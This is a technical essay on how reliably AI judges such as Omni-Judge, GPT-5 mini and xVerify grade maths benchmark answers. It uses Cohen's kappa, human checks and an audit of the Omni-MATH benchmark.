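Among solvers of similar accuracy, Omni-Judge was not consistently better at grading those that supplied its training data. It did better on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which supplied training data, than on NuminaMATH, which did not. But it did better on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one, even though only the smaller one supplied training data. The larger model is still partly familiar, since it belongs to the same family and probably writes in a similar style. These results give no sign that Omni-Judge has to train on a solver's answers to grade them well, but three solvers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

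### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa puts solvers of different accuracy on a more comparable scale. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the chance agreement, or how often the two graders would agree by luck. If GPT-4o returns TRUE for a share $q$ of the answers and Omni-Judge for a share $r$, then two graders that kept those shares but assigned their verdicts at random would agree with probability

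$$p_e = qr + (1-q)(1-r)$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A judge that always returns FALSE has $r = 0$, so $p_e$ and its observed agreement both equal $1-q$. Its kappa is therefore 0, however weak the solver is.

Gao and colleagues did not publish $r$, so calculating kappa requires an assumption. The simplest is that Omni-Judge returns TRUE as often as GPT-4o. This is plausible, since they report that the two judges gave each solver similar scores. With $q$ taken from the solver's accuracy on the full benchmark, the calculation for Mathstral is

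$$p_e = 0.1913^2 + 0.8087^2 = 0.691, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.958 - 0.691}{1 - 0.691} \approx 0.86$$

The table gives the same calculation for o1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. The last column does not use the assumption about $r$. It shows the values kappa would take if Omni-Judge were stricter than GPT-4o in every disagreement, or more lenient in every one.

| Solver | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Kappa if all disagreements run one way |
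|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 0.958 | 0.691 | 0.86 | 0.85 or 0.87 |
| o1-mini | 0.918 | 0.522 | 0.83 | 0.83 or 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.822 | 0.634 | 0.51 | 0.35 or 0.61 |

Mathstral's raw agreement is four points higher than o1-mini's, but their kappas differ by only 0.03, which is too small to mean much. The other five solvers have kappas between 0.76 and 0.86. Without Llama-3.1-70B, the average kappa is 0.82 for the familiar solvers and 0.83 for the unfamiliar ones, so the apparent advantage of unfamiliar solvers disappears.

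Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o on 82% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, but always returning FALSE would give 76%. GPT-4o probably accepted about 102 of this solver's 421 answers. If the 75 disagreements split evenly between answers only GPT-4o accepted and answers only Omni-Judge accepted, Omni-Judge rejected 37 or 38 of those 102, more than a third. On the same assumption, it rejected only about a tenth of the Mathstral answers that GPT-4o accepted.

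Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if one verdict is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports kappas near or below zero for judges that looked for rare violations by coding agents. Most items contained no violation, so chance agreement was close to 1 and a few disagreements about the positive cases were enough to lower kappa. The same could happen with a very weak maths solver. If it is right 2% of the time and two graders disagree on 2% of its answers, kappa is only 0.49.

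That doesn't explain the result for Llama-3.1-70B, because DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has almost the same accuracy and a kappa of 0.84. The result wasn't an accident of one training run either. The version of Omni-Judge built on Llama 3 also had its lowest agreement on Llama-3.1-70B's answers, at 77.67%, and its next lowest was 88.89%.

Gao and colleagues do not explain the low figure. Inconsistent grading by GPT-4o may be part of the cause, since no judge could closely match inconsistent verdicts. The human check of GPT-4o's verdicts included no answers from Llama-3.1-70B, so it can't rule this out. About 30 of this solver's answers also seem to be missing from the test, far more than for any other solver, perhaps because its responses were often unfinished or malformed.

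Other studies also find that raw agreement makes judges look more reliable than they are. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on choosing the better of two responses. Raw agreement with the human labels was higher than kappa for every judge on all three benchmarks. The average gap was 39 points on MT-Bench, where people could also declare a tie, and about 10 points on RewardBench, where one response was always better. Omni-Judge's gap is about 9 points for Mathstral and o1-mini and 31 for Llama-3.1-70B.

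Some researchers prefer a related measure, Scott's pi, which calculates chance agreement as if both graders returned TRUE at the same rate. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) switched to it because kappa adjusts for differences in that rate, and a comparison should detect those differences, among other things. The two measures are equal when the rates are the same, so the choice makes no difference under the assumption used here.

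Gao and colleagues do not report how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agrees with GPT-4o before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 91% comes from training on GPT-4o's verdicts. The untrained model might already be a fairly good grader, since in Laddha and colleagues' study it gave correct quick verdicts on 94.1% of easier maths answers.

### Agreement with people

Omni-Judge matched the human verdict on 86 of the 100 responses that students graded by hand. The 95% confidence interval, again from Wilson's method, is about 78% to 91%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that this method performs well on small evaluation sets, where the usual formula can fail. For example, if a judge matched people on all 100 responses, the usual formula would give a zero-width interval, as if the judge could never be wrong.

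GPT-4o matched people on 98 of the same responses. It must have been right where Omni-Judge was wrong on at least 12 responses, and the reverse can have happened on at most two. Chance would rarely produce such a lopsided split, so GPT-4o was clearly the better grader despite the small sample.

Omni-Judge's kappa against people is about 0.67, under the same assumptions that give GPT-4o a kappa of 0.95. The published results do not separate Omni-Judge's 14 errors into false acceptances and false rejections, so we can't tell from them whether it would raise or lower a solver's score.

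Greedy decoding normally gives the same verdict every time, so repeating the test would not make the judge look less accurate. This consistency is poor evidence of accuracy. Norman and colleagues found two judges that were almost perfectly consistent when regrading the same pairs but strongly preferred responses in one position.

### How the agreement rates fit together

Omni-Judge's agreement with people depends on how often it differs from GPT-4o, how often GPT-4o differs from people, and how far those cases overlap. Let $a$ be the share of answers on which GPT-4o differs from people and $b$ the share on which Omni-Judge differs from GPT-4o. Let $c$ be the share on which both happen. Since there are only two verdicts, Omni-Judge agrees with people whenever both happen. If people say TRUE and GPT-4o returns FALSE, a judge that differs from GPT-4o must return TRUE. Omni-Judge's disagreement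 with people is therefore

$$d = a + b - 2c, \qquad 0 \le c \le \min(a, b)$$

With $a = 2\%$ and $b = 9\%$, $d$ is between 7% and 11%, which puts Omni-Judge's agreement with people between 89% and 93%.

To reach 93%, Omni-Judge would have to be right every time GPT-4o is wrong. At 89%, it would repeat all of GPT-4o's mistakes and add its own. A figure near 89% is more plausible, because Omni-Judge was trained to imitate GPT-4o. Even if the two kinds of disagreement were independent, the result would be 89.6%.

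This range applies only if both rates describe the same items. The 98% comes from 100 responses and the 91% from 3,569 others, so the range is a rough estimate. The range for Omni-Judge would also widen to between 84% and 98% if GPT-4o matched people only 93% of the time, the low end of its confidence interval.

The direct measurement of 86% is below the estimated range, though its confidence interval overlaps that range. GPT-4o made two errors on the 100 hand-graded responses and Omni-Judge made 14, so by the same formula the two judges must have agreed on between 84 and 88 of them. That is less than the 91% agreement in the larger test, which helps to explain why the direct measurement is lower.

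Chance could explain the gap. If the true agreement rate were 91%, two judges would agree on 88 or fewer of 100 responses about 16% of the time, but on 84 or fewer only about 1% of the time. The shortfall is a little more surprising because two of the three solvers in the human check, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and the larger Qwen model, had above-average agreement in the larger test. The third, GPT-4o, was not in that test, and Omni-Judge may have had trouble with its answers. The human sample also covered every difficulty level and may have contained more hard problems than the full benchmark.

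Together, the two estimates suggest that Omni-Judge matched people somewhat less than 90% of the time on solvers like these. At a 10% error rate, it would give about 440 wrong verdicts for each solver graded on the full benchmark, compared with about 90 for GPT-4o at a 2% error rate.

The figure may not carry over to other material. Norman and colleagues found that more than half of their 21 judges moved at least four places in the rankings from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness.

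### Ranking the solvers

Many people use a benchmark mainly to find out which solver is better, and a judge's errors may not matter for that purpose. Gao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge ranked the tested solvers in the same order as GPT-4o did, and they take this as proof that Omni-Judge is usable.

A fairly poor judge could pass the same test. A judge that never accepted a wrong answer but rejected a fifth of each solver's right ones would give o1-mini 48.4% instead of 60.5%, o1-preview 42.0% instead of 52.6% and Mathstral 15.3% instead of 19.1%. Every solver's score would fall by the same proportion, so the order would not change.

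Errors that vary between solvers can change the order, but only if they are large enough to close the gap between two scores. The eight solvers form 28 pairs, and in 12 of these a gap of at least 16 points separates one of the o1 models from a weaker solver. Only three pairs are within three points of each other:

- Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 1.6 points apart
- DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and NuminaMATH, 2.7 points apart
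- the two Qwen models, 3.0 points apart

The matching order for these pairs is modest evidence in Omni-Judge's favour. But the closest pair is only 1.6 points apart, or about seven answers out of 450, so another set of problems could easily have changed their order, whichever judge did the grading.

Researchers who test automatic metrics for translation and summarisation have had the same difficulty. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) showed that a single translation system that is much better or worse than the rest can make a metric look more reliable than it is. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the standard test rewards metrics for ranking pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart, and that people don't use metrics this way in practice.

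Thakur and colleagues had people grade nine solvers' answers to 400 trivia questions, then compared the results with those of several automatic graders. One grader, which accepted any response containing a reference answer, agreed only moderately with people on individual answers (Scott's pi of 0.64), but its ranking of the solvers had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. It ranked them about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, whose pi was 0.87. A crude grader can therefore rank solvers well if its errors affect them all in a similar way, but its scores may still be wrong.

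Rankings are also least stable in close comparisons. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined leaderboards on which language models judge general chat responses. The top model stayed the same each time a judge repeated its grading, but the models in two to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs on a leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. Most of that uncertainty came from the choice of prompts rather than the judge.

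All of Omni-Judge's results here are from 2024, on solvers released that year, the best of which got 61% of the problems right. Ballon and colleagues found in January 2026 that the ranking did change with the judge when the solvers were newer. The same raw agreement would also mean less for these newer solvers. If a solver is right 85% of the time, a judge that always returns TRUE agrees with an accurate grader 85% of the time, and 91% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.66.

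## Testing the judge on stronger models' answers

The solvers in the 2024 tests got at most 61% of Omni-MATH right. In January 2026, Ballon and colleagues published an audit of Omni-Judge using answers from five 2025 solvers, which scored between 75% and 90%. They first cleaned the benchmark, then had Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, a newer and stronger OpenAI model, grade the same answers.

### Cleaning the benchmark

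A PhD-level mathematician read all 4,428 problem statements twice, checking that each problem could be solved from the information given and that a judge could grade an answer to it against a reference answer. The mathematician edited 647 statements (14.6%). Some edits repaired LaTeX code, and others restored missing content, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. Some contest questions had their parts listed as separate entries, and the later parts made no sense without the first.

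The mathematician also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) that do not suit a judge that compares final answers:

| Tag | Problems | Why comparing answers fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 115 | The reference answer is only a phrase such as "Yes, proven" |
| Image | 61 | The solver may need a figure that it never received |
| Estimation | 54 | The contest awarded points for getting close |
| Should delete | 25 | The entry is empty, is a duplicate or contains its own solution |

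The counts add up to 255 because some problems have more than one tag. The last group also includes entries with no reference answer, as Ballon, Algaba and colleagues note in *Dataset Card for Omni-MATH-2*.

That left 4,181 problems, or 94% of the benchmark. The subset that Gao and colleagues made for rule-based grading keeps only 64%. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) filtered more strictly than the audit, dropping problems that depend on a figure and those whose reference answer describes a family of solutions instead of a value. That policy would exclude the "$m \neq 1$" problem, which is difficult to grade.

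### Two judges, two rankings

All five solvers received the same prompt to solve the problem and box the final answer. Omni-Judge used its standard prompt. GPT-5 mini used a prompt adapted from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and returned the extracted answer, its reasoning and a verdict.

| Solver | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference in points | Rank |
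|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% | +6.50 | 3rd to 1st |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% | −0.12 | 1st to 2nd |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% | +1.06 | 2nd to 3rd |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% | +5.50 | 4th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% | +4.36 | 5th |

GPT-5 mini marked about 272 more of Gemini's answers correct than Omni-Judge did, which moved Gemini from third place to first. Its move past GPT-5 is not surprising, since the two were only about two answers apart under Omni-Judge.

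The reversal between Gemini and Kimi is more serious because Kimi appears clearly better under Omni-Judge and Gemini appears clearly better under GPT-5 mini. Under Omni-Judge, the 95% intervals are 86.0% to 88.0% for Kimi's score and 82.3% to 84.5% for Gemini's. Under GPT-5 mini, they are 85.8% to 87.9% for Kimi and 89.0% to 90.8% for Gemini. These intervals allow for the limited number of problems but assume that every verdict is correct.

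In 2024, Omni-Judge and GPT-4o ranked eight solvers identically, but those solvers' scores spanned 41 points. The five newer solvers' scores fall within 12 points of each other under Omni-Judge and within 11 under GPT-5 mini, so a judge's errors can more easily change the solvers' ranking.

### Difficulty and field

Ballon and colleagues divided the problems into four tiers of difficulty. For all five solvers, the gap between the two judges' scores was largest in the hardest tier. Among fields, it was largest in calculus, followed by algebra. The calculus result is less certain because the field has only 203 problems, even with precalculus included, compared with 1,876 in algebra. The authors don't explain the pattern. One possibility is that answers in these fields are more often formulas, which can take many equivalent forms, while the answer to a counting problem is usually a number.

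Judges other than Omni-Judge also disagree more often on hard problems. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the same 4,181 problems to compare ways of organising teams of AI agents. They graded the answers with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, instead of Omni-Judge, then had two other open models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B, regrade them. Pairs of judges disagreed on 3.4% to 5.8% of all 16,724 answers, and on 5.3% to 9.7% of agent teams' answers to problems in the top four of ten difficulty levels.

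Disagreement also increased with the accuracy of the solver. A single attempt by gpt-oss-120b solved 57% of the problems, and on those answers gpt-oss-120b and Llama disagreed 4.4% of the time. The best team, made up of copies of the same model, solved 89%, and disagreement rose to 6.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the concentration of disagreements to hard problems with more borderline or hard-to-compare answers. A more accurate team gives more correct answers to such problems, and the judge has to recognise those answers as correct.

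### What the 96.4% figure means

The audit's best-known result is that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of its disagreements with GPT-5 mini. This figure covers only GPT-5's answers. The two judges disagreed on 338 of those answers, and two PhD-level mathematicians annotated a sample of 100. The mathematicians decided which verdict was mathematically correct, even when the reference answer was wrong.

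| | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts in the sample | 86 | 12 |
| Involving a dataset error | 5 | 9 |
| Wrong verdicts without a dataset error | 81 | 3 |

Excluding dataset errors (wrong reference answers or faulty problem statements), 84 wrong verdicts remain. Omni-Judge gave 81 of them, or 96.4% (95% confidence interval about 90% to 99%). Ballon and colleagues give each total with a margin of one and do not explain why two of the 100 cases do not appear under either judge.

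Omni-Judge's most common error, in 75 cases, was misjudging whether two answers were equivalent. In ten cases it did not follow its instructions properly, and in two it extracted the wrong answer. Some wrong verdicts had more than one cause. GPT-5 mini misjudged equivalence only once.

The 96.4% figure is a share of disagreements, so it is a poor measure of how often Omni-Judge is wrong. If two judges graded the same 10,000 answers, and one made 27 mistakes while the other made one, on a different answer, the first would be wrong in 27 of their 28 disagreements (96.4%), even though 99.7% of its verdicts were correct.

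To estimate Omni-Judge's error rate, the 81 cases have to be scaled up to all 338 disagreements and divided by the number of answers:

$$\frac{0.81 \times 338}{4181} \approx 6.5\%$$

That is about 274 wrong verdicts, with a sampling range of roughly 6% to 7%. The same calculation gives GPT-5 mini about ten wrong verdicts, or 0.2%. Both estimates leave out dataset errors and any answers that both judges got wrong, because nobody annotated the 3,843 answers on which they agreed. The true error rates are probably higher.

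An error rate near 6.5% is no worse than the 2024 results suggest. Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-5 mini on 91.9% of GPT-5's answers, almost the same as its 91.8% agreement with GPT-4o on o1-mini's answers in 2024. But Cohen's kappa is only about 0.70 for GPT-5's answers, compared with 0.83 for o1-mini's, because GPT-5 is right more often.

Ballon and colleagues conclude that Omni-Judge is "fundamentally miscalibrated" and cannot tell the solvers apart. The 96.4% does not show this, because an excellent judge could have the same figure. The two judges rank Gemini and Kimi in opposite orders, which is better evidence, although they still agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs of solvers.

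### Errors in opposite directions

If Omni-Judge made about 274 errors on GPT-5's answers, it may seem odd that GPT-5's score differed by only one point between the judges. The published totals show why. GPT-5 mini accepted about 44 more answers than Omni-Judge did, and the judges disagreed on 338. So GPT-5 mini alone must have accepted 191 answers, and Omni-Judge alone 147:

| | GPT-5 mini accepts | GPT-5 mini rejects | Total |
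|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge accepts | 3,343 | 147 | 3,490 |
| Omni-Judge rejects | 191 | 500 | 691 |
| Total | 3,534 | 647 | 4,181 |

These counts are accurate to within an answer or two, because the published scores are rounded.

By the sample's proportions, about 64 of the 338 disagreements were GPT-5 mini's errors, dataset errors or unexplained cases. Even if all 64 were among the 147 answers that only Omni-Judge accepted, the other 83 would be false acceptances. By the same reasoning, at least 127 of the 191 answers that only GPT-5 mini accepted were false rejections by Omni-Judge. Omni-Judge therefore made many errors of both kinds, which largely cancelled out in the score.

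The two kinds of error were similar in number but very different in rate. Omni-Judge rejected 5.4% of the answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, but it accepted 22.7% of those that GPT-5 mini rejected. If these rates were the same for every solver, a solver with a score of $s$ under GPT-5 mini would lose

$$0.054\,s - 0.227\,(1-s)$$

under Omni-Judge. The table compares this prediction with the actual loss.

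| Solver | Predicted loss in points | Actual loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.4 | 4.4 |

The predictions are poor, so differences in accuracy alone cannot explain why some solvers lost more than others. Something about the solvers' answers must have changed how Omni-Judge graded them.

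Response length is one possible explanation for the change in ranking, because Omni-Judge's 4,096-token window left room for only about 2,650 tokens of response. The five GPT-5 responses that Ballon and colleagues print had between 11 and 796 tokens and would have fitted easily. If Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude wrote longer solutions, the window may have cut off some of their final answers, and part of the change would then come from the settings rather than the judge itself. The data and code are public, so another team could test this by counting the tokens and regrading the longest responses with a larger window.

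Notation could also matter. If the judge is poor at recognising equivalent answers, a solver that often writes answers in an unusual form will lose more marks.

### A difficult equivalence

In one disagreement, the judges had to decide whether two formulas are equal for every positive integer $n$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(n+1-i,\ 2i-1) = \left\lceil \frac{n(n+1)}{3} \right\rceil$$

The brackets on the right mean rounding up. One formula was the reference answer and the other was GPT-5's answer, which GPT-5 mini accepted and Omni-Judge rejected.

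The formula holds for $n = 3$ and $n = 4$. For $n = 3$, the terms $\min(3, 1)$, $\min(2, 3)$ and $\min(1, 5)$ add up to $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$, and the right-hand side is $12/3 = 4$. For $n = 4$, the sum is $1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7$, and $20/3$ is about 6.67, which rounds up to 7. The second case rules out a formula that rounds down, which would be correct at $n = 3$ but give 6 at $n = 4$.

A short calculation proves that the formulas always match. The term $2i-1$ is no larger than $n+1-i$ as long as $i \le (n+2)/3$. Let $k$ be the largest integer that satisfies this. The first $k$ terms are then the odd numbers from 1 to $2k-1$, which add up to $k^2$. The remaining terms count down from $n-k$ to 1, so the whole sum is

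$$k^2 + \frac{(n-k)(n-k+1)}{2}$$

Every $n$ leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3, which gives three cases:

| $n$ | $k$ | Sum | $n(n+1)/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3m$ | $m$ | $3m^2 + m$ | $3m^2 + m$ |
| $3m+1$ | $m+1$ | $3m^2 + 3m + 1$ | $3m^2 + 3m + \frac{2}{3}$ |
| $3m+2$ | $m+1$ | $3m^2 + 5m + 2$ | $3m^2 + 5m + 2$ |

The values are equal in the first and third cases, and rounding up makes them equal in the second.

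Omni-Judge writes its verdict immediately after extracting the answer, so, unlike GPT-5 mini, it cannot try values of $n$ or do this algebra first. The mathematicians also found the case hard, and consulted a panel of five language models. The panel included GPT-5, whose own answer was being judged, but the proof settles the case without the panel.

Omni-Judge's 75 equivalence errors also include easier cases, such as the conical flask problem, in which it only had to rewrite $\frac{1}{2}$ as $\frac{3}{6}$. The audit does not separate easy cases from hard ones, so it cannot show how many of the errors a little written reasoning would have prevented.

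### Problems that neither judge could grade

Ballon and colleagues also ran both judges on the five solvers' answers to the 247 tagged problems. The judges disagreed on 176 of the 1,235 answers, or 14%. Omni-Judge was wrong in 64.8% of these disagreements and GPT-5 mini in 6.8%. The rest were too ambiguous to settle or had no reference answer. GPT-5 mini was again the better judge, but both made mistakes that reading the answers better would not have fixed.

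For 28 of the 61 problems with an image, GPT-5 replied that it did not have enough information and asked for what was missing. The authors checked and found that it was right each time. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. This happens when a judge is instructed to compare the reply with a reference answer, because a request for a diagram never matches a number. On the full benchmark, 28 such verdicts would lower a solver's score by 0.6 points, even though its replies were sensible.

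The estimation problems come with their own scoring rules. One asks how many integers up to 1,000,000 are "almost-square", meaning that they are a product $a \cdot b$ with $a \le b \le \frac{4}{3}a$. The correct count is 130,348, and GPT-5 estimated 143,498. If $A$ is the estimate and $C$ the correct count, the contest's rule gives

$$25 - 65 \times \frac{|A - C|}{\min(A, C)} = 25 - 65 \times \frac{13{,}150}{130{,}348} \approx 18.44$$

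points out of a possible 25. (The paper gives the maximum as 20.) Omni-Judge returned FALSE because the numbers differ. The two judges agreed on 88% of GPT-5's estimates, but they often agreed in rejecting good ones, so here high agreement is a poor sign of accuracy.

Proof problems fail for a different reason. The judge was supposed to compare only final answers, so neither a TRUE nor a FALSE verdict would have shown whether a proof was sound. For example, one Putnam problem asks the solver to prove or disprove that a certain circle exists. GPT-5 answered "True" and gave a proof. The reference answer is "Proven: such a circle S exists", but Omni-Judge returned FALSE.

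Language models can grade proofs when asked to. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, found that automated graders and people gave the same score to almost all solutions in recent proof competitions. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes made serious grading errors and gave some solvers higher scores than people did. Proof problems can therefore be kept, but they need a different grader from the one used for final answers.

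The problems tagged for deletion can produce undeserved marks. One asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem statement at a particular contest in November 2023. Nobody could work this out without the question papers, but GPT-5 gave the correct answer, 22, and Omni-Judge accepted it. Ballon and colleagues see this as a sign that GPT-5 may have seen the benchmark during training, but no judge could detect that from the answer alone.

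A solver that got every clean problem right but had every tagged one counted as wrong would score 94.4% on the full benchmark. Scores are already near 90%, so the tagged problems matter much more than they did when the best solver reached 61%.

### Wrong reference answers

The cleaning did not include a systematic check of the reference answers, because that would have required solving some very hard problems correctly. In 11 of the 100 disagreements they examined, the annotators still found a wrong or incomplete reference answer, such as the list of four pairs that leaves out (9, 2). Another three involved a problem statement whose ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve the problem.

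These 14 cases account for nine of GPT-5 mini's 12 errors. The annotators assessed whether answers were mathematically correct, so they counted it as an error when a judge followed a wrong reference and rejected a correct answer. Excluding these cases makes the comparison fairer to the judge that follows the reference more closely, but it also hides the benchmark's wrong references, which still affect solvers' scores.

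Scaling up the 11 cases gives an estimate of about 37 wrong reference answers among the 338 disagreements, or 0.9% of the clean problems. The real number is probably higher, because when GPT-5 is right and the reference answer is wrong, two competent judges will usually both reject GPT-5's answer, and the case won't appear among their disagreements. Such cases would be among the 500 answers that both judges rejected, but nobody annotated those, so we don't know how many are GPT-5's mistakes and how many are the benchmark's.

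Errors can be far more common on harder benchmarks. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review that found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised 135 of the problems and removed 12. A better judge could not have corrected the scores on those problems.

### How far the audit's conclusions reach

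The scores show no sign that GPT-5 mini favours GPT-5, although both come from the same company and language models used as judges may favour their own family. Replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini raised GPT-5's score by one point and Gemini's by more than six. Human annotators also found only three errors by GPT-5 mini that did not involve a dataset error, all on GPT-5's answers, where favouritism should have been easiest to see.

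*BrokenMath* (2025) tested for family bias on a different task, judging whether a solver noticed that a theorem was false. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, gave the solvers almost identical scores. That is reassuring about family bias, but we can learn little from it about how accurately either model compares answers.

A more important limit is that the mathematicians annotated disagreements on the clean problems only for GPT-5. The largest differences in score were for Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude, and nobody checked which judge was right about those answers. GPT-5 mini marked about 128 more answers correct for Gemini than for Kimi. Its errors would have to favour Gemini by at least that many answers to reverse the order, and it made about ten errors in total on GPT-5's answers. Gemini's lead is therefore probably real, but annotating 100 disagreements on its answers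 would have provided better evidence.

The two judges also had different prompts and training, and only GPT-5 mini reasoned before its verdict, so the audit cannot show how much each difference contributed.

### Other tests of Omni-Judge

An earlier test used weaker solvers and a wider range of questions. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Omni-Judge with general-purpose models on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to questions from five benchmarks, three of them in maths. People graded 500 of these answers. The paper also used VerifyBench and its harder version, whose responses have human-checked labels and include numbers, expressions, multiple-choice answers and text.

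| Judge | Kappa with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 94.15% | 84.30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 89.05% | 80.20% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 80.20% | 67.70% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 79.95% | 61.30% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | Not tested | 66.95% | 76.00% |

Omni-Judge's kappa with GPT-4o was also 0.81, close to the values of about 0.83 that the original Omni-MATH results imply for most solvers. So its agreement with GPT-4o carried over to new questions fairly well. But its accuracy did not carry over to VerifyBench, where it scored 14 points below GPT-4o and only slightly above Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model not trained as a judge and one generation older than Omni-Judge's base model. On the harder version of VerifyBench, Omni-Judge was less accurate than the rule-based checker, although the two were almost level on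 a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

Subject matter partly explains these results, since Omni-Judge was trained only on competition maths and VerifyBench covers more than that. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is slightly smaller and was not trained specifically as a judge, did almost as well as Omni-Judge on agreement with people and much better on both versions of VerifyBench. A newer base model can therefore make up for not being trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, at least on varied questions.

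## Training small judges that outdo GPT-4o

Omni-Judge grades less accurately than GPT-4o, the teacher that supplied its labels. But a judge trained mostly on a teacher's verdicts can become more accurate than the teacher, and the xVerify paper reports that some of its judges did. How much more accurate the judge is, and sometimes whether it is more accurate at all, depends on the answers in the test, who labelled them and the prompt.

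### How a judge can beat its teacher

Suppose a teacher grades many similar correct answers and wrongly returns FALSE for a random 5%. A small judge trained on these labels learns to give TRUE a probability of about 95%. With greedy decoding it always picks the more probable verdict, so it returns TRUE every time and makes none of the teacher's errors. This doesn't take many examples, because even with five, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is about 0.1%.

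The same process makes consistent errors worse. If the teacher rejects 80% of the correct answers that leave out a unit, the judge learns to give TRUE a probability of 20% for such answers and rejects them all. In general, if the teacher's error rate on one kind of answer is $e$, a perfect imitator's error rate on that kind is

$$e' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } e < \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 1 & \text{if } e > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

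Suppose the teacher misjudges 2% of ordinary answers and 80% of a troublesome kind that makes up 3% of the total. Its overall error rate is 4.3%, compared with 3% for the perfect imitator, although the imitator does worse on the troublesome answers. A real small judge also adds mistakes that can easily cancel the gain, as they probably did for Omni-Judge.

Human labels can remove some of the consistent errors. For xVerify, GPT-4o graded every training response twice and people settled the disagreements. Suppose GPT-4o has an error rate of $e$ on one kind of answer, and the two passes err independently. Both passes are then wrong on a share $e^2$ of those answers, and the rest end up with the right label. The judge learns the wrong verdict only if $e^2$ is above one half, so the error rate must exceed 71%, compared with 50% for a single pass. At an error rate of 80%, 64% of the labels would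 still be wrong. It therefore mattered that people also graded the more challenging maths items when both passes agreed.

Added equivalent forms get their labels from how they are made, not from grading. GPT-4o rewrites the reference answer in another form, which can be labelled TRUE as long as the rewrite is correct. From these examples, a judge can learn to accept unusual expressions that GPT-4o might not recognise in a solver's response. The rewrites don't help with kinds of answer that nobody thought to rewrite.

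### xVerify against GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues compared their judges with GPT-4o on xVerify's test set and on its generalisation set, which contains unfamiliar datasets. Humans checked the labels in both sets. GPT-4o returned only a verdict, as xVerify does. The table gives accuracy on the maths items.

| Judge | Test set (2,331 items) | Generalisation set (1,948 items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.80% | 94.76% |
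| xVerify, 0.5B | 94.64% | 91.94% |
| xVerify, 7B | 96.44% | 94.87% |
| xVerify, 8B | 95.97% | 94.61% |
| xVerify, 14B (Qwen2.5) | 96.22% | 95.74% |
| xVerify, 32B | 96.31% | 95.59% |

Nine of the 14 xVerify judges beat GPT-4o on the test set's maths items, but only four did on the generalisation set, so part of their lead comes from familiarity with the datasets.

The leads are also small. On the generalisation set, the 7B judge beat GPT-4o by two answers and the 14B judge beat it by 19, with 83 errors to GPT-4o's 102. A lead of 19 would be clearly more than chance only if the 14B judge and GPT-4o shared at least 46 errors, and the published totals don't show how many they shared. Picking the best of 14 judges also slightly overstates its accuracy.

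The totals do show what kinds of error the judges made. If a judge makes $E$ errors and has an F1 of $F$, the number of right answers it accepted is

$$\frac{F \cdot E}{2(1-F)}$$

On the generalisation set this gives 371 for GPT-4o, whose F1 was 87.91%, and 314 for the 0.5B judge, whose F1 was 80.00%. The smallest judge therefore rejected 57 more right answers than GPT-4o. The same calculation for the others gives:

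| xVerify judge | Errors | False rejections compared with GPT-4o | False acceptances compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 157 | 57 more | 2 fewer |
| 7B | 100 | 9 more | 11 fewer |
| 14B (Qwen2.5) | 83 | 11 fewer | 8 fewer |
| 32B | 86 | 20 fewer | 4 more |

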